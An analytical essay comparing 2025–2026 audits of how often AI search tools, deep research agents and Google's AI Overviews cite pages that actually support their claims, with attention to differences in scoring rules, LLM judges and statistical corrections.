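In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test of eight generative search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked every tool for the source article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which a conventional Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

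The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). Government Technology reported that error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, with ChatGPT Search at 67%. Many of the links were also dead. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 102 had citations that led to an error page and only nine correctly cited the original article, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

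These figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary answers lack support, because users seldom paste in a passage and ask where it came from, and the test had no answers to compare with cited pages. The researchers also criticized tools for citing syndicated or copied versions of articles. These copies draw readers away from the original publisher, but they would pass a test of support because they contain the same text. Some of the publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, which may have made their articles harder to find. In those cases the tools could have declined to answer, but they usually guessed.

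### Separate scores for links, relevance and support

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, scored each citation on whether its link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the claim. An LLM judge made the last two decisions. The researchers call the last score "factual accuracy," but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. The table shows seven of the models.

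| Model | Link works (%) | Page is relevant (%) | Page supports the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For most models, nearly every link worked and most of the cited pages were on topic, but many pages did not support the claims they were cited for. GPT-5.4 would have ranked first in an audit of links alone, with a share of working links that rounded to 100%, but fewer than half of its citations passed the support test.

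Onweller and colleagues' scoring rules are strict in some ways. If a passage has one citation at the end, they apply it to all the uncited sentences before it, whereas the 2023 audit credited a citation only to its own sentence. They also assess each citation separately, so two pages that each support half of a sentence can both fail. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but don't report how often it agreed with people.

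The sample may also be smaller than it appears. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but they say Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid report for 96.7% of them. That percentage matches 29 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. The other models' success rates also fit a total of 30.

### Whether deeper search makes citations worse

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two models could make for each report. With a limit of two calls, cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures were 16.7% and 57.9%. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came as the limit rose from two calls to ten. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

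Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that the more pages a model has to combine, the more often it attaches a fact to the wrong page. But reports that draw on more searches may also contain more detailed claims, which are harder to support. If those reports also leave more sentences uncited, the rule that assigns uncited sentences to the next citation would lower the score further. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The researchers also don't say how many citations each percentage is based on, and a report produced with two tool calls probably has few.

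*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the overload explanation. Many deep research systems divide the work among agents that search and summarize, agents that write notes, and an "orchestrator" that assembles the report. The study examined three such open-source systems by comparing sentences that each agent wrote with the material it had received. Agents that summarized one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of its sampled sentences.

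In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports originated with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting the source of a supported claim. The LLM judge used to produce these figures matched human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of other agents' notes. These changes raised citation recall by about five points without making the reports worse.

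## Why audits of Google's AI Overviews give different figures

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries with source links that appear above its ordinary search results. Two academic teams audited them in 2026. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used health questions and estimated that 43.3% of the cited statements they could check lacked support. Both figures could be right because the teams measured different things.

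| | Trending-query audit (Xu) | Health audit (Agnoli) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | March 13 to April 21 | September 16 to 18 |
| Queries | 55,393 trending searches | 3,611 health questions |
| Overviews returned | 7,583 | 3,481 |
| Unit judged | Atomic claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages that count | Any page cited in the overview | Only pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
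| Uncited statements | Checked against all the cited pages | Left out of the score |

Xu and colleagues collected popular searches from Google Trends daily and ran them through an automated browser. Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, split the resulting overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each with the cited pages. It found direct support for 84.6% of the claims and looser support for another 4.4%, which the researchers also counted as supported. The pages did not address 7.0% of the claims. The remaining 4.1% contradicted a page or concerned a point on which the pages disagreed. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described a flyby.

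Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, which comes with physicians' criteria for a good answer. They used HallOumi, a model from the start-up Oumi, to check whether the cited pages supported the overviews' statements. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the checkable statements as supported. After correcting for its errors, the researchers estimated 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

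### Which pages could count as support

In Xu and colleagues' audit of trending queries, a claim passed if at least one page cited anywhere in the overview supported it and none contradicted it. The overviews cited a median of eight pages. Agnoli and colleagues checked each claim only against the pages that Google had attached to its paragraph or bullet. If an overview gives a drug's dose and cites page A, but the dose appears only on page B, cited two paragraphs later, Xu and colleagues would count the dose as supported and Agnoli and colleagues would not.

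Under the broader rule, a claim can fail because its sources conflict, but this was true of only 1.4% of claims. More often, a claim that its own citation doesn't support should pass because another source in the overview supports it, so the 11.0% figure is probably lower than it would be if each claim were checked only against its own citations. The narrower rule is closer to the verifiability that the 2023 Stanford audit measured, because it tests whether a reader who follows the link will find the information there, not just whether it is somewhere in the overview's sources.

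Agnoli and colleagues attribute the gap between the two audits to Xu's simpler questions and different judge. The choice of pages may matter as much as either. The size of its effect is unknown because neither team scored its overviews both ways, but it could be large, given how common citation mistakes were in the AI-Q system that Hirsch and colleagues studied.

### Short searches and long medical questions

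About three-quarters of the trending queries had three words or fewer. Just over half were about sport, but many of those did not trigger an overview, so sport accounted for only 37% of the overviews. Some web page usually states the answer to a question about a schedule or a result. The HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words and often asked for advice that depended on several circumstances, so a single page was less likely to contain the whole answer.

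The health audit's long, complex questions probably lower its support rate, but its results suggest the effect is modest. Before correction, support fell from 52.2% on the least complex questions to 46.3% on the most complex. When Agnoli and colleagues kept only single-turn questions of 44 words or fewer, support rose from 47.1% to 49.9%. Even those questions are much longer than a typical trending search, so the comparison may understate the effect of very short queries.

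Health as a topic doesn't seem to explain the difference either. It was the best-supported of the 19 topics in the trending-query audit, at 94.8%, though that figure comes from only 74 overviews.

Trending queries also led to some claims being wrongly counted as unsupported. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support, largely because people were asking about the weather. Overviews gave current temperatures and forecasts, which had changed on the cited pages by the time the crawler saved them. The same thing happened with searches about school closures. These cases make Xu and colleagues' unsupported share too high, so the real gap between the audits is smaller than the published figures suggest.

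AI Overviews may also have changed between the audits. Google launched a new model, Gemini 3.5, in May, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026). The trending-query audit took place before the launch and the health audit after it, but neither can show whether a newer model affected support.

### Atomic claims and whole paragraphs

Splitting text into atomic claims gives an overview credit for each fact it gets right. One overview about the 2026 NFL Draft produced 13 claims, including that the draft lasts three days and separate claims for several broadcasters. Simple facts like these are easy to support, so they lower the measured failure rate. Xu and colleagues also found, in a sample of 100 overviews, that the model doing the splitting had missed about 17% of the facts, which therefore went unchecked.

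Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet as one statement. HallOumi tested each factual sentence in a statement separately, and the statement passed if at least half of those sentences did. But each sentence needed support from a single passage on one page, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages would tend to fail.

Scoring a larger unit than the atomic claim can raise or lower the score. In a paragraph of two sentences with three facts each, if one fact in each sentence lacks support, four of the six atomic claims pass, but both sentences fail and so does the paragraph. If the first sentence is fully supported and the second is entirely unsupported, only three of the six claims pass, but the paragraph counts as supported because half its sentences are. The half rule offers no leniency for a bullet with only one sentence, so the health audit is stricter there. On balance,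 this difference between the audits probably lowers the health figure, but it is the hardest one to judge.

### How strict the judges were

Xu and colleagues had two people relabel 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 from each of its five categories. The final human labels matched 98 of them, and in the other two Grok had overstated the support for the claim. One of these errors was among just 20 verdicts of direct support, the category that covers most of the claims. If both misjudged claims were wholly unsupported, and the same error rate held throughout, the unsupported share would be about 15% instead of 11.0%.

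HallOumi agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support and HallOumi did not. It recognized 76.1% of the statements that the coders considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported (its specificity). Agnoli and colleagues used these rates in a standard correction for imperfect tests:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

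Correcting the observed 47.1% for the two error rates gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or about 56.7%. The confidence interval is wide because the error rates come from only 67 and 33 statements. Only one person coded each statement, so the researchers couldn't measure how often coders disagreed.

HallOumi's strictness therefore accounts for about ten percentage points of the gap. Even at the top of the interval, 31.4% of the checkable statements would lack support, nearly three times the share Xu and colleagues found.

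### Uncited statements and unreadable pages

The health audit's overviews contained 24,060 statements, but Agnoli and colleagues scored only 12,175 of them. They excluded 4,271 headings and conversational remarks, which need no source, and 4,996 factual statements to which Google had attached no citation. They also excluded 2,618 factual statements for which at least one cited page was unreadable and no readable cited page supported the statement.

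Citation recall, the 2023 audit's main measure, counts uncited statements as failures. HallOumi classified 5,735 of the 12,175 checkable statements here as supported, or 47.1%. Including the 4,996 uncited statements raises the total to 17,171 and lowers the share to 33.4%. The corrected estimate of 56.7%, or about 6,900 supported statements, falls to 40.2%.

| Statements in the total | Number | Supported, before correction (%) | Supported, after correction (%) |
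|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable statements only | 12,175 | 47.1 | 56.7 |
| Plus uncited factual statements | 17,171 | 33.4 | 40.2 |
| Plus statements with unreadable pages | 19,789 | 29.0 | 34.9 |

The last row also follows the 2023 audit in treating a page that won't open as not supporting the claim. That rule is probably too harsh, because a page that blocks automated visits may open normally for a person.

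The 40.2% figure measures something closer to citation recall than the published 56.7% does, but it is still not comparable with the 2023 average of 51.5%. The 2023 audit asked people whether citations fully supported each sentence, whereas here a classifier passed a whole paragraph if half of its sentences had support. The 2023 average also covers four other products, which answered a much broader mix of questions. The 11-point difference is therefore not evidence that generative search engines have become worse.

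Xu and colleagues' 11.0% can't be converted in the same way. They checked every claim against all of an overview's sources, so an uncited claim could still pass. Every overview in their sample also had at least one reference. In the health audit, 327 overviews (9.4%) had none, and the share rose to 17.6% for high-risk questions.

The two teams treated missing pages in opposite ways, which makes their audits look more alike than they otherwise would. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites, so they counted claims that depended on a Facebook post or YouTube video as unsupported. They calculated that the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3% if every failed claim that might have had such support did have it. The health audit counted a statement with one unreadable page if another page supported it, and otherwise left it out of the score. That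 rule can remove failures but not successes, so it inflates the supported share. If all 2,618 of the statements it removed were failures, support among cited statements would be 38.8% before correction instead of 47.1%.

### Whether supported answers are more accurate

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (.01) between an overview's accuracy score and its share of supported statements. They had another language model, GPT-4.1, grade each overview against the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness combined, compared with 39.2% for those with citations.

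The researchers offer three possible explanations:

- The online sources may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, so that sticking to them doesn't make an answer more accurate.
- Google's Gemini model may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages it retrieves.
- Gemini may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it.

Systems that look for citations after writing an answer also did poorly in Worledge and colleagues' experiment. Agnoli and colleagues couldn't tell the explanations apart; doing so would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

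A fourth possibility is that the test could not detect much of a relationship. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. A cited page can support every sentence of an answer that leaves out something a physician would want, so support was unlikely to predict most of the score. Overviews also averaged only about four checkable statements each, and the classifier that judged these statements disagreed with people on about a fifth of them. That much noise can hide a weak correlation. On the shorter questions, the correlation between support and the combined score was .06, small but statistically significant.

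Overviews with and without citations had similar average accuracy, but they answered different kinds of questions. Those without citations more often answered long, high-risk questions, including emergencies, for which overviews scored well because they usually told people to seek care. The similar averages therefore don't show that citations have no effect on accuracy.

Other studies have found a clear relationship between whether the evidence supports an answer and whether the answer is correct. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports on 16,800 answers to questions about retail data. Of the answers that the retrieved evidence supported, 63% were correct, compared with 2.6% of the others. A model probably can't answer questions about a company's own records from its training, so it has to find the evidence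 or guess. But its training data includes a great deal about common illnesses, so it can often give sound medical advice with a poor citation or none.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), an expert evaluation, also found a link between evidence and accuracy, in this case for individual statements. Statements were least often factual when the model had made up its own source instead of using a retrieved passage. Agnoli and colleagues compared averages for whole overviews, which could miss such a pattern because the physicians' criteria may not address the unsupported sentences.

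### Oumi's analysis for the New York Times

Google's AI Overviews became more often correct but less often fully supported in a non-academic study that Oumi carried out for the New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with short answers, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article. But the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to 40%.

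According to Oumi's blog, an overview counted as fully supported only if its sources supported every claim, including details that went beyond the question. The correctness score covered only the answer to the question. Some overviews in the 56% may therefore have had good evidence for the answer but none for an added detail. Longer overviews would also fail more often, which is one possible reason for the increase.

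When Oumi counted individual claims instead of whole overviews, it found support for 67%. Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims, but only 41.9% of their overviews had every claim supported. The remaining 58.1% is close to Oumi's 56%. The same audit can therefore report a failure rate of one in nine or more than half, depending on whether it counts claims or overviews.

Oumi also checked less of each page than either academic audit. Google's links often point to a specific passage, and Oumi checked only those passages, excluding overviews where it couldn't find them. It counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. It judged claims with HallOumi++, an unreleased successor to HallOumi. Agnoli and colleagues compare their 47.1% with Oumi's 67% as results from the same classifier, but the two audits used different versions and ran them on different amounts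 of text.

### What Google's objection affects

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes." He said that SimpleQA contained incorrect information and did not reflect what people search for. In a later statement to Ortiz, Google added that the study "uses one AI to grade another."

Errors in SimpleQA's answers affect the 85% and 91% figures directly, because Oumi used those answers to decide which overviews were correct. They have little effect on the support figures, since a judge can compare an overview with a web page without knowing the right answer. The 37% and 56% figures still depend partly on the answers, because they include only overviews marked as correct. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a version of SimpleQA cleaned up by Google are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original.

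The complaint about unrepresentative searches applies to both sets of figures. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and OpenAI designed it for models without web access. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz the complaint was "somewhat valid." Neither the 91% nor the 56% should be read as a rate for everyday searches. But Oumi used the same questions in both rounds, so their difficulty can't explain why support fell while accuracy rose.

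The objection to using AI as a judge applies more to the finding about unsupported claims. Oumi checked its judge by hand, but one of the samples it describes contained only 25 accurate overviews, and outsiders can't test HallOumi++ because it is unreleased. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for building such models. Still, the finding that many overviews contain at least one unsupported claim does not depend on Oumi's judge alone. Xu and colleagues found nearly the same share using a different model and ordinary trending searches. There is no comparable independent check of the increase from 37% to 56%.
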